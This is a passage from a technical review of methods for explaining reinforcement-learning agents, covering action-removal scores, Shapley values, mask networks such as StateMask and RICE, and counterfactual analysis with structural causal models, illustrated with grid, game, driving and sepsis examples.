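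Gross mentions that a model checker could show whether avoiding a particular treatment affects patients, but doesn't report a result for such a query. The two survival rates imply that, whichever treatments a researcher removes, patients' chance of survival under the best remaining policy is between 63.3% and 87.5%. Removing treatments therefore lowers that chance by at most about 24 percentage points, even if the only option left is no treatment.

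Gross also trained an agent that matched the best possible survival rate, and found that 21.6% of its patients survived without ever receiving treatment. That figure counts only survivors the agent chose never to treat. If no patients were treated, at least 63.3% would survive in this model. Gross and the ICU-Sepsis paper both warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

### Actions that a robot has to come back for

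*A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, by Sakai and colleagues, scores an action by blocking it in one particular state for the rest of the episode. The importance is how much this lowers the chance of reaching the goal:

importance = P(goal | action allowed) − P(goal | action blocked)

The method assumes that the agent always reaches the goal when the action is allowed, so the first probability is 1.

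The program estimates the second by putting a simulated agent in the state, making it take some random actions and then letting it follow its policy. If the agent returns to the same state before reaching the goal, the program counts the run as a failure, because the agent has come back for an action it can no longer take. The importance score is the share of runs that fail this way. An agent that starts in front of a key it needs will come back for it after the random actions, whereas an agent in the middle of an open room can take another route.

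The researchers tested this in a grid where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The score peaked near the key at step 7, the door at steps 14 to 16 and the goal at step 20. They trained new agents with extra rewards at steps 7 and 16. These agents learned the task in fewer episodes than agents with extra rewards at two random steps, but the difference was not significant when one of the random steps was also 7 or 16. In a separate study, 60 people rated explanations based on the high-scoring steps above explanations based on random ones.

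The score is too low for an important choice that the agent can't return to. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a motorway interchange, where the choice is important but the score is low because a car that drives past never returns. For such cases, they suggest comparing the expected reward with and without the action.

### Good substitutes hide importance

Removing actions one at a time can make a whole group of important actions look unimportant. In X, no single removal lowers the expected return by more than 0.05, because the agent always has another good action left. Removing actions 1 and 2 together lowers it by 0.10, and removing the best three lowers it by 0.80. Likewise, if one of two lanes into an exit is closed, a driver can still use the other, but closing both makes the driver miss the exit.

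Shapley values are one way to deal with this. Beechey and colleagues use them to divide an action's probability among the features of a state, but they can also divide the value of having options among the actions. We define the value of a set of actions as the value of its best action, with an empty set worth 0. We then add the actions to an empty set in random order and credit each one with the amount by which it raises the set's value. An action's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

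For X, there is a shortcut:

1. Any of the four actions can provide a 10% chance of success, so each gets 0.10/4 = 0.025.
2. Only actions 1, 2 and 3 can raise this to 80%, so each of them gets another 0.70/3 = 0.233.
3. Only actions 1 and 2 can raise it to 85%, so each gets another 0.05/2 = 0.025.
4. Only action 1 can raise it to 90%, so it gets the last 0.05.

In Y, each action gets 0.30/4 = 0.075, and action 1 gets another 0.60. The table compares these values with the loss from removing each action alone, for an agent that always takes the best action available.

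| Action | X: cost of removal | X: Shapley value | Y: cost of removal | Y: Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.258 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 |

Shapley values divide the credit among the three good actions in X, so none of them looks unimportant just because the others are available. But the Shapley values in a state always add up to the value of its best action, whether or not the choice matters. If all four actions succeeded 90% of the time, each would get 0.225, which is more than actions 2 to 4 get in Y. Shapley values are therefore more useful for comparing actions within a state than for finding the states where a choice matters.

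The value assigned to the empty set of actions also affects the result. Zero makes sense when the value is a chance of success, but the driver's returns are all negative, so a value of zero would make having no options better than taking the exit. A researcher would have to decide what happens to a driver with no available actions.

This split is only an illustration, but published methods apply Shapley values to an agent's options in similar ways. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) divides credit among the tools available to a language-model agent, such as a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. It runs the agent on the same request with different sets of tools and measures how similar each response is to the one with all tools available. With eight tools there are 256 possible sets, so it removes each tool alone and then samples other sets at random, for about 130 runs in total.

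Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring one. This is weak evidence that the scores identify useful tools, because the test uses the same measure of similarity as the scores. A tool that caused the agent to give a wrong answer would also get a high score, since removing it would change the response. Horovicz also notes that the scores don't show which tools work well together.

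Much more computation is needed if the agent has to adapt to each set of options. *Data-Driven Evaluation of Training Action Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines an "Action Shapley" value for the actions used in training. Calculating it requires a new policy for every subset of those actions, which would mean more than a million policies for 20 actions.

### Finding actions that an agent can do without

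Researchers also remove actions to speed up training, since an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to try useless options. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, look for actions that barely affect the next state. They define an action's effect as the KL divergence between the next states it leads to and those the policy leads to on average. To estimate it, they train a network to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after. The effect is then the average of

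ln( P(a | s,s′) / π(a|s) )

where s′ is the next state and P(a | s,s′) is the network's probability that the agent took action a. If no action changes anything, seeing the next state doesn't help the network guess, and the effect is 0. If the agent picks four actions equally often and each has a different result, the network can always guess correctly, and each action has an effect of ln 4 = 1.39.

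Substitutes are a problem here too. If two of the four actions have identical results, the network can still narrow its guess to those two, so each has an effect of ln 2 = 0.69. A threshold would keep both or drop both, but the agent needs exactly one. Liu and colleagues therefore first group actions with similar results, then compare the effects within each group.

One test was a maze where the agent moves by switching thrusters around its body on or off. Six thrusters give 64 combinations, many of them redundant. For example, switching all six on has the same result as switching them all off, because the thrusts cancel out. The method learned faster than standard training in this maze, in eight grid tasks and in three Atari games. Without the grouping step, it still beat standard training in most of the grid tasks. In two of them, both this version and standard training failed, while the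 methods with grouping did better.

The method would keep steering into a barrier as an option because it changes the next state a lot, even though that doesn't make it valuable. Liu and colleagues' score can help an agent avoid wasted moves, but it can't rank actions by how much they affect the return.

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Where to Intervene*, deal with continuous actions that have many parts, such as the forces on each joint of a robot. They use *knockoffs*, which are decoys that look like the real thing but can't have any effect:

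1. At each step, the policy draws two actions. The agent carries out one and only records the other as a decoy.
2. A statistical model predicts the reward and the next state from the current state, the real action and the decoy.
3. For each part of the action, the method compares how much the real version and the decoy contribute to the predictions.
4. It keeps the parts that beat their decoys by a large enough margin in at least half of several separate batches of data.

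A useless part is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it, so the number of parts that lose by a wide margin indicates how many useless parts won by a similar margin. Zhang and Cai set the margin so that at most about 10% of the selected parts should be useless.

To test this, they added 50 useless parts to the actions of three simulated robots and used the first 4,000 steps of training to choose which parts to keep. The method kept all the real parts and almost none of the useless ones. The table shows the average final rewards over ten runs with two standard training algorithms, PPO and SAC.

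| Robot | Algorithm | All parts | Selected parts | Real parts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 152 | 572 | 568 |
| Ant | SAC | −208 | 732 | 818 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 620 | 1,932 | 2,131 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 4,748 | 6,874 | 6,640 |
| Hopper | PPO | 703 | 1,711 | 1,737 |
| Hopper | SAC | 138 | 2,424 | 2,511 |

The added parts had no effect, which makes them easier to detect than parts with a small or occasional effect. In a more realistic test, a simulation of sepsis treatment based on hospital records, the method selected vasopressors and intravenous fluids and left out beta blockers and diuretics. Zhang and Cai explain that the excluded drugs may affect patients but have no direct effect on the organ failure score the agent was trying to improve.

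The method makes one selection for the whole task, so it can't show in which states an action matters. A robot may need a joint only to get up after a fall, but the method would either keep that joint in every state or remove it from all of them.

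## Networks trained to predict which steps matter

Simulating the effects of other actions is slow, and an agent's own action values may be missing or wrong. Several groups have therefore trained separate networks to score the importance of each step. Training takes time, but a trained network can score every step of a new episode almost immediately.

### Predicting the final reward

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, trained a model to predict how an episode ends from a recording of its states and actions. The model needs no action values and no access to the policy. A neural network and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs) turn each step into a single number. The model then predicts the final reward y as a weighted sum:

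y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

where f_t is the number for step t and T is the length of the episode. The weight w_t is the importance of step t.

In the standard version, the weights are the same for every episode, so if step 50 has a large weight, it counts as important in every game of Pong, wherever the ball is at that moment. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues either look for steps that correlate strongly with the highly weighted ones or train a small extra network to set the weights for each episode.

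The weights show which steps help to predict the result, not which actions caused it. Suppose an agent always takes action 1 in states X and Y. It succeeds 90% of the time from either, so the recordings contain no evidence that another action would usually do much more damage in Y. The weights can also be high when it is already too late to act. In a game of Pong that the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, in which the agent missed the ball. Those steps predict the loss very well, but the mistake may have come earlier.

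Guo and colleagues therefore also tested the weights by interfering with the agent. They found the 30 steps that most often ranked as important across 2,000 winning episodes, then forced the agent to act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best of four other ways of scoring the steps. The advantage was much smaller in two games between simulated humanoid robots. The win rate fell by 35 points, compared with 34 for the best alternative, in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner has to get past a blocker. It fell by 43 points, compared with 41, in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shoot-out. Both differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

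A correlation can still be useful. In another experiment, the runner faced a blocker that had learned to win by falling over in a way that confused the runner. In games the runner lost, EDGE gave high weights to the moments when the blocker fell. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those moments, the runner's win rate rose by 35 points, compared with 25 for the best alternative method.

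*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) presents Deep State Identifier, a method that works from video. One network learns to predict an episode's return from its frames. According to Saulières, a second network looks for frames that are sufficient to make that prediction. This could help with recordings of people or real robots, which may come without a list of actions or a simulator. But a frame can be sufficient for predicting the return without showing an important choice. For example, the last frame may be sufficient if it shows a scoreboard.

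### Learning when random actions do no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, trained a network by changing the agent's actions during play. At each step, their *mask network* either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. It learns to replace actions only where this doesn't change the average return, so the steps it leaves alone are the important ones. (This is not the same as an action mask.)

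The objective is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected return. A mask that never intervened would achieve a perfect zero, so the full version also requires it to replace at least a certain share of actions. Training works as follows:

1. Run the original agent 500 times to estimate its expected return.
2. Run new episodes with the mask network. In each state, the network gives a probability of intervening. When it intervenes, a random action other than the agent's choice takes the place of that choice.
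3. Estimate from these episodes how intervening in each state affected the return.
4. Adjust the mask network with the training algorithm PPO, usually adding a small bonus for intervening, and go back to step 2.

The agent's policy never changes. A step's importance is the finished network's probability of leaving the agent's action alone.

Random actions can also improve on a poor policy, so the masked agent might end up with a higher return than the original. Cheng and colleagues therefore limit each adjustment. If the original agent wins 80% of its games and the masked agent 70%, the next version of the mask should bring the win rate to between 70% and 90%, no further from 80% than before. If the masked agent starts to do too well, training reverses direction and lowers its return.

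Replacing action 1 with a random other action lowers the chance of success by an average of 0.32 in X and 0.60 in Y. These drops equal the HXP scores. If the mask earned a bonus of 0.4 for intervening, it would intervene in X but not in Y.

An ideal mask would therefore intervene either always or never in a given state. Researchers rank steps by the mask's probabilities, but values between 0 and 1 partly reflect how far training has progressed. A step scored 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as important as one scored 0.4.

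### A simpler mask that can hide mistakes

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training by assuming that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. The masked agent's expected return then can't exceed the original's, so there is no need to guard against it. The mask network simply maximises

R′ = R + αm

where R is the ordinary reward, m is 1 when the mask intervenes and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus. Across eight tasks, this reduced training time by an average of 17%, and the scores did about as well in fidelity tests. Training still took between 22 minutes and 25 hours, depending on the task.

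The assumption fails when the agent is about to make a serious mistake. If it is about to take action 4 in X, it has a 10% chance of success, which a random other action would raise to 85%. A mask that maximises reward will replace action 4 with a random one, so the step that explains the failure gets a low importance score.

*StateMask* had already reported a test of a reward-maximising mask on weak agents in four games. In all four, this simpler mask changed the agents' returns more than the full method did. In Breakthrough, a board game in which pieces race to the far side, the change was 29% with the simpler mask and 13% with the full method. The simpler mask also did poorly on fidelity. The full method is therefore the better choice for investigating why an agent fails, even though it takes longer to train.

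### How the fidelity test works

Guo and colleagues introduced the fidelity test that later papers adopted. The version in *StateMask* has these steps:

1. Score every step of a recorded episode of length L, and take the top K% of steps.
2. Find the longest unbroken run among them, and call its length l.
3. Replay the episode up to the start of that run, take l random actions, and let the policy finish the episode.
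4. Record the change in the final reward, d, and compare it with the largest possible change, d_max.

The fidelity score is

log(|d|/d_max) − log(l/L)

A higher score is better (EDGE uses the opposite sign, so lower is better there). The score is positive if the share of the reward that changes is larger than the share of the episode that was random.

The formula favours short runs, sometimes too much. Suppose an episode has 200 steps and two methods each mark 20 of them. The first marks 20 steps in a row, and random actions there change the reward by 40% of the maximum, so its score is ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. The second marks scattered steps, so the test changes only one of them. If that changes the reward by 4% of the maximum, the score is ln(0.04/0.005) = 2.08, which is higher even though 19 of the 20 marked steps were never tested. *RICE* avoids this by comparing windows of a fixed length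 and choosing the one with the highest average importance.

Cheng and colleagues report that StateMask had the highest fidelity scores in all ten games tested, for every K from 10% to 40%. They also replaced the agent's actions at the top 10% of steps, this time without requiring the steps to be consecutive. The table shows the resulting drop in win rate, in percentage points, or in reward for the last two rows.

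| Game | EDGE | State value | Lazy-gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 7 | 18 | 19 | 89 |
| Pong | 63 | 0 | 36 | 85 |
| StarCraft II | 70 | 77 | 72 | 83 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 3 | 15 | 29 | 36 |
| Connect4 | 33 | 26 | 23 | 35 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | 0 | 19 | 25 | 30 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Pole balancing (reward) | 79 | 5 | 0.5 | 128 |
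| Pendulum (reward) | 59 | 256 | 135 | 571 |

StateMask's lead is large in Breakthrough, Pong and the two balancing tasks, but small in several other games. It also disappears when the researchers randomize the agent's actions at more steps. When they did this at the 30% of steps ranked most important, the StarCraft II agent's win rate fell by 97 points, whichever of the four methods ranked the steps.

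The comparison with older scores is weaker than it looks. Cheng and colleagues rank states by their state value and attribute this method to Amir and Amir and to Huang and colleagues, but both of those groups used differences between action values. A state can have a high value even when the choice of action matters little, so this ranking's poor results are unsurprising. The lazy-gap is a fairer comparison because it is close to the best action value minus the average, but at least four of the agents had no action values, so the researchers had to approximate them.

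StateMask also has an advantage because its test uses random actions, and it is the only one of the four methods that learns from them. A test that replaced actions differently, such as by repeating the previous action, would show whether the ranking holds more generally.

### Checking for missed steps

Grushin and colleagues point out that the fidelity test can miss important steps that have low scores. Comparing the masked agent's return with the original agent's gives some protection against this. If the mask network wrongly treated an important step as unimportant, it would often replace the action there, and the return would change.

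In Cheng and colleagues' ten games, the masked agent's return differed from the original agent's by 5% on average, ranging from zero in pole balancing to 15% in DouDizhu. But a small difference can also mean that the mask rarely replaces the agent's actions with random ones. In five of the games, including pole balancing, the researchers set the bonus for replacing actions to zero, which left little incentive to replace more of them. A convincing result would need both a small change in return and a large share of random actions.

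Even then, the mask can miss steps whose effects cancel out. Suppose half of an agent's episodes pass through X, where it mistakenly takes action 4, and the other half pass through Y, where it takes action 1. The agent succeeds in 50% of all episodes. The table shows what happens when the mask replaces the agent's actions with other, randomly chosen ones.

| Where the mask intervenes | Success in X | Success in Y | Overall success |
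|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Only in X | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Only in Y | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| In both | 85% | 30% | 57.5% |

Intervening in both states changes the overall result by only 7.5 points, so a mask that has to replace many actions may mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad steps within one episode can hide each other. The same can happen between episodes because the objective uses the average return.

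### Steps that can replace each other

A mask network learns which actions an agent needs to keep, but there may be several sufficient sets. Suppose a delivery robot passes two charging points and stops at both, although one charge is enough. It succeeds 90% of the time if it charges at least once and 30% of the time otherwise. A random action makes it drive past. With RICE's objective and a bonus of 0.05 for each intervention, the possible masks score as follows:

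| Stops the mask replaces | Chance of success | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The first | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The second | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Replacing one stop at a time would make both stops look unimportant. The mask does better because it has to keep one of them. But keeping either stop works equally well, so which mask the network learns may depend on chance during training. Someone who sees only the learned mask would think that one stop was essential and the other irrelevant.

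The fidelity test can't resolve this because it measures a step's importance while the policy chooses every other action, whereas the mask network learned it while other actions were random. If the mask keeps the second stop, the test replaces that action but lets the robot make its usual first stop. The robot still succeeds, so the mask appears to be wrong.

Training several mask networks from different random starting points could reveal such substitutes. If some of them keep a step and others don't, the step probably has a substitute. This would multiply the training time, which could already reach a day for a single network.

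### Restarting training at the important steps

An agent that keeps making the same mistake may improve if it practises the situations where its choices matter most. Cheng and colleagues tried this by restarting the simulator at the steps StateMask scored highest and continuing the agent's training from there. A weak Breakthrough agent's win rate rose by 69 percentage points, but it rose by 66 to 69 points with the other three scoring methods, so the choice of steps made little difference in this game.

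Practising only the critical situations can also make an agent worse at everything else. *RICE* illustrates this with an agent that modifies malware to test whether a detector still recognises it. The original agent evaded the detector 34% of the time. After training only from critical states, it succeeded 51% of the time when it started from one, but just 36% from the normal start.

RICE therefore mixes the two kinds of start:

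1. With a probability of 25% or 50%, depending on the task, run the agent through an episode, find the step with the highest importance score, and restart the simulator there. Otherwise, begin at the normal start.
2. Continue training from that state, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.
3. Repeat with a new episode.

RICE identifies unfamiliar states by training a network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random parameters. The predictions are poor in states the agent has rarely visited, and the size of the error sets the extra reward.

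The next table compares average final rewards. "Random states" means the same procedure with restarts at randomly chosen steps of an episode. The first four tasks use simulated robots, and the malware row shows the percentage of successful evasions.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical states only | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
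| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Reacher | −5.8 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −2.7 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Malware | 42 | 49 | 50 | 49 | 58 |

RICE came first in every task, but the importance scores contributed little in the four robot tasks, where random restarts alone achieved 86% to 94% of the total improvement. The scores seem to have mattered much more in the other four tasks. For example, random restarts achieved only about a fifth of the improvement in driving and made the agent worse in network defence. The malware results are less certain because they varied a lot between runs.

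In one driving example, the agent's car crashed into another after changing lanes. The mask network marked the moment when the car crossed two lanes into the other car's path, which was early enough to avoid the crash. After further training, the agent took a different route and reached its destination.

Some important steps aren't useful to practise. An agent that already takes action 1 in Y has nothing left to learn there, although the step would get a high score. *RICE* suggests filtering out states where the agent has already settled on the best action. The method also depends on the agent having visited most of the states that a good policy would reach. If the agent has never come near the goal, its episodes won't contain the situations it needs to practise.

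### Masks for several agents

In a game with several agents, StateMask explains one agent at a time and treats the others as part of the environment. *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) gives each agent its own mask network and lets the agents share lists of the states in which their masks intervened. Each agent then concentrates on states that the others have explored less. Maliha and Hougen tested this on Pong, Connect4, DouDizhu, a football game and a motorway with several cars, and report higher fidelity and faster learning than earlier methods.

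These results don't show that the method can explain an existing team of agents, because the policies keep learning together with the masks and may adapt to the random actions, as lazy agents do.

The main formula for training the masks also pushes their average output towards 0.5, the threshold below which an agent acts randomly. This target is the same whether a task has many important decisions or hardly any. The description of the algorithm is also inconsistent, because the masks should make agents act randomly only in unimportant states, but the sharing step labels those same states critical. Anyone using the shared lists would need to check whether the program fills them with important or unimportant states.

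## Whether an action caused what actually happened

The outcome of an action depends partly on chance, so a bad decision can turn out well. HXP, like the other scores that average over possible futures, measures how much an action changes the chance of an outcome. It is designed not to depend on what actually happened, so it gave its highest score to a move towards a hole that the agent missed only by slipping. After an accident, however, people often want to know whether a particular action caused it.

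*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the distinction with a car. A driver may wonder whether braking hard will avoid an accident, and simulations of similar moments can answer that. Someone may later ask whether the hard braking prevented the accident. This question is *counterfactual* because it is about how the same drive would have gone without the braking.

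*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where establishing fault in court means showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the poor care.

### Replaying the episode with the same luck

A counterfactual needs a model of how chance enters the episode. Researchers write the next state as

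s′ = f(s, a, u)

where u stands for all the chance events that affect the step. This is called a *structural causal model*. Once the state, the action and u are fixed, only one next state is possible. To judge an action, a researcher then:

1. infers from the recorded episode which chance events could have produced it,
2. keeps those events fixed,
3. changes the action, and
4. works out what would have happened.

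Suppose the driver takes the exit and spends an hour stuck behind an overturned lorry, so the trip home takes 70 minutes instead of 10. In the replay, the lorry still blocks the slip road. Staying in lane would have taken 25 minutes, so taking the exit made the trip 45 minutes longer that evening, although it saves 15 minutes on average.

### Two coins

The driver can see the lorry, but most chance events leave no such trace. Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which succeeds half the time. The action gap, the advantage and the HXP score are all 0. The agent takes action 1 and succeeds. Whether action 2 would have succeeded as well depends on how chance works:

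| What decides the result | Action 1 succeeds on | Action 2 succeeds on | If the agent had switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin for both actions | Heads | Heads | It would still have succeeded |
| Opposed results | Heads | Tails | It would have failed |

The coin must have landed heads in both cases. The choice made no difference if both actions used the same coin, but it determined the outcome if the two actions had opposite results.

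More data can't show which model is right. Each run shows the result of only one action, and either action succeeds in half of its runs under both models. Even an experiment that picks actions at random would produce the same statistics under both models. A third model, with a separate coin for each action, would also fit the data, and under that model switching actions would have succeeded half the time.

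Reusing a simulator's random numbers in the replay gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the programmer turned random numbers into events. Two programs for the same game can have identical probabilities and still produce different answers about what would have happened.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag settle the matter by assumption. In their *Gumbel-max model*, every possible next state gets a score, and the state with the highest score is the one that occurs:

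score(s′) = ln P(s′ | s,a) + g(s′)

Here g(s′) is a random number drawn for that state from a *Gumbel distribution*. A computer can generate it as −ln(−ln v), where v is a random number between 0 and 1. Likely states start with higher scores, and this distribution makes each state's chance of having the highest final score exactly equal to its probability.

For a replay, the researcher draws many sets of luck values under which the observed state has the highest score. The new action can change the probabilities but not the luck values, so another state may now have the highest score. In the two-coin example, both actions have the same probabilities, so the scores and the resulting state stay the same. The Gumbel-max model therefore always gives the one-coin answer.

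Its main attraction is *counterfactual stability*, which means that the observed outcome i can change to another outcome j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than that of i. Suppose an action leads to outcomes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20%, and an alternative leads to them with probabilities of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The agent takes the first action and gets B. Oberst and Sontag show that one model consistent with these probabilities implies that the alternative would have led to C. This is odd, because the alternative makes C less likely and leaves B as likely as before. Under counterfactual stability, the alternative could only have led to B or D.

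Stability is plausible, but as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge, it can't be tested with any data. The answer can also depend on how the researcher describes the states. Suppose the two actions in the coin example are going through a left or a right door. If "success" is the same state behind either door, then under the Gumbel-max model, switching would certainly have succeeded. If success behind the left door and success behind the right door are separate states, each has its own random draw, and the chance that switching would have succeeded falls to two thirds.

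Oberst and Sontag used the model to look for mistakes in a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients and trained a policy on their records, deliberately leaving out blood sugar and diabetes. Standard methods estimated that the new policy was better than the one used to treat the patients, but it was much worse.

The researchers then replayed each patient's record under the new policy. About 10% of the patients had died but survived in the replay. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, and the replay predicted a quick discharge. A doctor with access to the full record could have spotted the error. The replays were as overoptimistic as the standard estimates because they relied on the same incomplete model, but the researchers could use them to identify which patients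 to look at.

### Finding the few actions worth changing

Often nobody knows in advance which action to question. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) searches for the changes to at most k actions that would have improved an episode most. It uses the Gumbel-max model to calculate how likely each next state would have been, given what actually happened at that step.

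The method works backwards from the end of the episode. Let h(s,r,c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with at most c changes left. It is the larger of these two values:

- **Keep the recorded action:** its immediate reward, plus the average of h(s′, r − 1, c) over the possible next states.
- **Change it:** the highest total for any other action, calculated in the same way but with h(s′, r − 1, c − 1), because one change has been used up.

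The backward method avoids trying every combination of changes. In an episode with 20 steps and 11 possible actions, there are 1.14 million ways to change exactly three actions. The number of calculations the backward method needs is proportional to n²mTk, where n is the number of states, m the number of possible actions, T the number of steps and k the number of changed actions. With five states, n²mTk is 16,500 in this example.

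Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to records of 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of a patient's symptoms on a five-point scale, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the session. For most patients, changing up to three themes would have improved the outcome only modestly. The expected improvement was more than 3% for a fifth of them.

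For one patient it was 9.5%. The suggested changes were concentrated at three points in the treatment, the first when the patient had begun to get worse after a period of recovery. At that point, the method often replaced work on thought patterns with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to take up activities again. A clinical psychologist who worked on the original trial considered this sensible, because work on thought patterns is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

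These changes don't show that the therapist made a mistake, because the method infers the luck in each step from the patient's later scores, which the therapist couldn't have known at the time. Tsirtsis and colleagues note that even the best possible policy can look wrong in hindsight. They stress that the results depend heavily on the causal model they chose. If therapists picked themes partly because of something the severity score doesn't capture, the estimated effects of those themes could be wrong.

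### Bounds instead of a single answer

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities across all the causal models that fit the known transition probabilities, instead of choosing one model.

A brute-force calculation would be hopeless. One possible setting of chance is a complete list of where every action in every state would lead, and with ten states and four actions there are 10⁴⁰ such lists. Lally and colleagues prove that short formulas give the same result. Let p be the probability of what actually happened, and q the probability of the outcome of interest under the alternative action. Without further assumptions, the limits are

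lowest = max(0, (q − (1 − p))/p)

highest = min(1, q/p)

Suppose the agent in Y takes action 1 and succeeds, and we treat success or failure as the immediate result. Imagine 100 equally likely settings of the random factors. Action 1 succeeds in 90 of them, and action 2 in 30. Since action 1 succeeded, the actual setting is one of the 90. Action 2 succeeds in at most 30 of those 90, and in at least 20, because action 1 fails in only 10 settings. The chance that action 2 would also have succeeded is therefore between 20/90 (22%) and 30/90 (33%).

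Lally and colleagues usually narrow the limits by assuming counterfactual stability and *counterfactual monotonicity*. Under monotonicity, the observed outcome must be at least as likely in the replay as it was originally, and an outcome that could have happened but didn't must be no more likely. The Gumbel-max model can violate monotonicity. In one of their examples, it raises the probability of an outcome that didn't happen from 60% to 65%.

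The table shows the chance that action 2 would have succeeded, given the actual result of action 1:

| Episode | No assumptions | Stability and monotonicity | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins, success | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| X, success | 83–94% | 85–94% | 94% |
| Y, success | 22–33% | 30–33% | 33% |
| X or Y, failure | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |

After a success, the limits for X and Y are narrow enough to conclude that action 1 probably made the difference in Y but not in X, whichever model is right. After a failure, which is what people most often want to explain, the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. Under them, action 2 could not have prevented the failure, but without them it might have prevented every failure.

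This disagreement doesn't show up in average scores. Under the Gumbel-max model, choosing action 1 instead of action 2 in Y turns failure into success in 60% of all episodes and never turns success into failure. Under another model that fits the same data, it turns failure into success in 70% of episodes and success into failure in 10%. The average benefit is 60 percentage points under both models.

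Lally and colleagues used the limits to find *robust* alternatives to recorded episodes, meaning those with the highest expected reward in the worst case. The next table compares their worst-case return, averaged over 100 episodes, with that of alternatives based on the Gumbel-max model. In GridWorld, the agent heads for a goal on a grid and has to avoid a dangerous cell.

| Task | Robust method | Gumbel-max |
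|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, fairly predictable | 346 | 304 |
| GridWorld, highly random | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust method should do better in this comparison, because only it is designed to maximize the worst-case outcome. Average results were more mixed. In a sepsis episode that had ended disastrously, the Gumbel-max alternative did better on average, but neither method reliably improved on the actual outcome. In the highly random GridWorld, the robust method often repeated the recorded actions because no change was guaranteed to help. Using the formulas was also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

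### The fewest changes that guarantee a better result

The limits above assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from data, each with a margin of error. It then looks for the fewest changes that would have been enough, whichever causal model and whichever probabilities within the margins are correct.

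Let V(k) be the highest expected return that a policy can guarantee in the worst case with at most k changes to the recorded actions. For a target return λ, a *minimal robust counterfactual intervention* is a policy with at most k* changes such that

V(k*) ≥ λ, and V(k) < λ for every k < k*

The guarantee covers the average return over the possible replays, so an individual replay may still end badly.

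In one GridWorld episode, the agent walked into a fire. With one change allowed, the method sent the agent back towards the start at its second move. Most replays then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the method replaced the move into the fire, and more than 60% of the replays reached the goal. The number of changes needed therefore depends on whether the user wants to know why the agent burned or why it didn't reach the goal. In a sepsis episode in which the patient died, allowing more changes led to more replays ending in recovery and fewer in death.

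Under the Gumbel-max model, fewer changes often appeared to be enough, especially in the predictable GridWorld and the aircraft task. Someone who relied on it might blame a single action even though changing that action wouldn't reliably have helped.

More data solves only part of the problem. In a related GridWorld test, Lally and colleagues used recorded episodes to estimate the return of a better policy, whose true return was 333. The lower and upper limits on the estimate averaged 183 and 398 with 10,000 simulated runs, and 241 and 389 with a million. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the limits were 249 and 387, because the causal model was still unknown.

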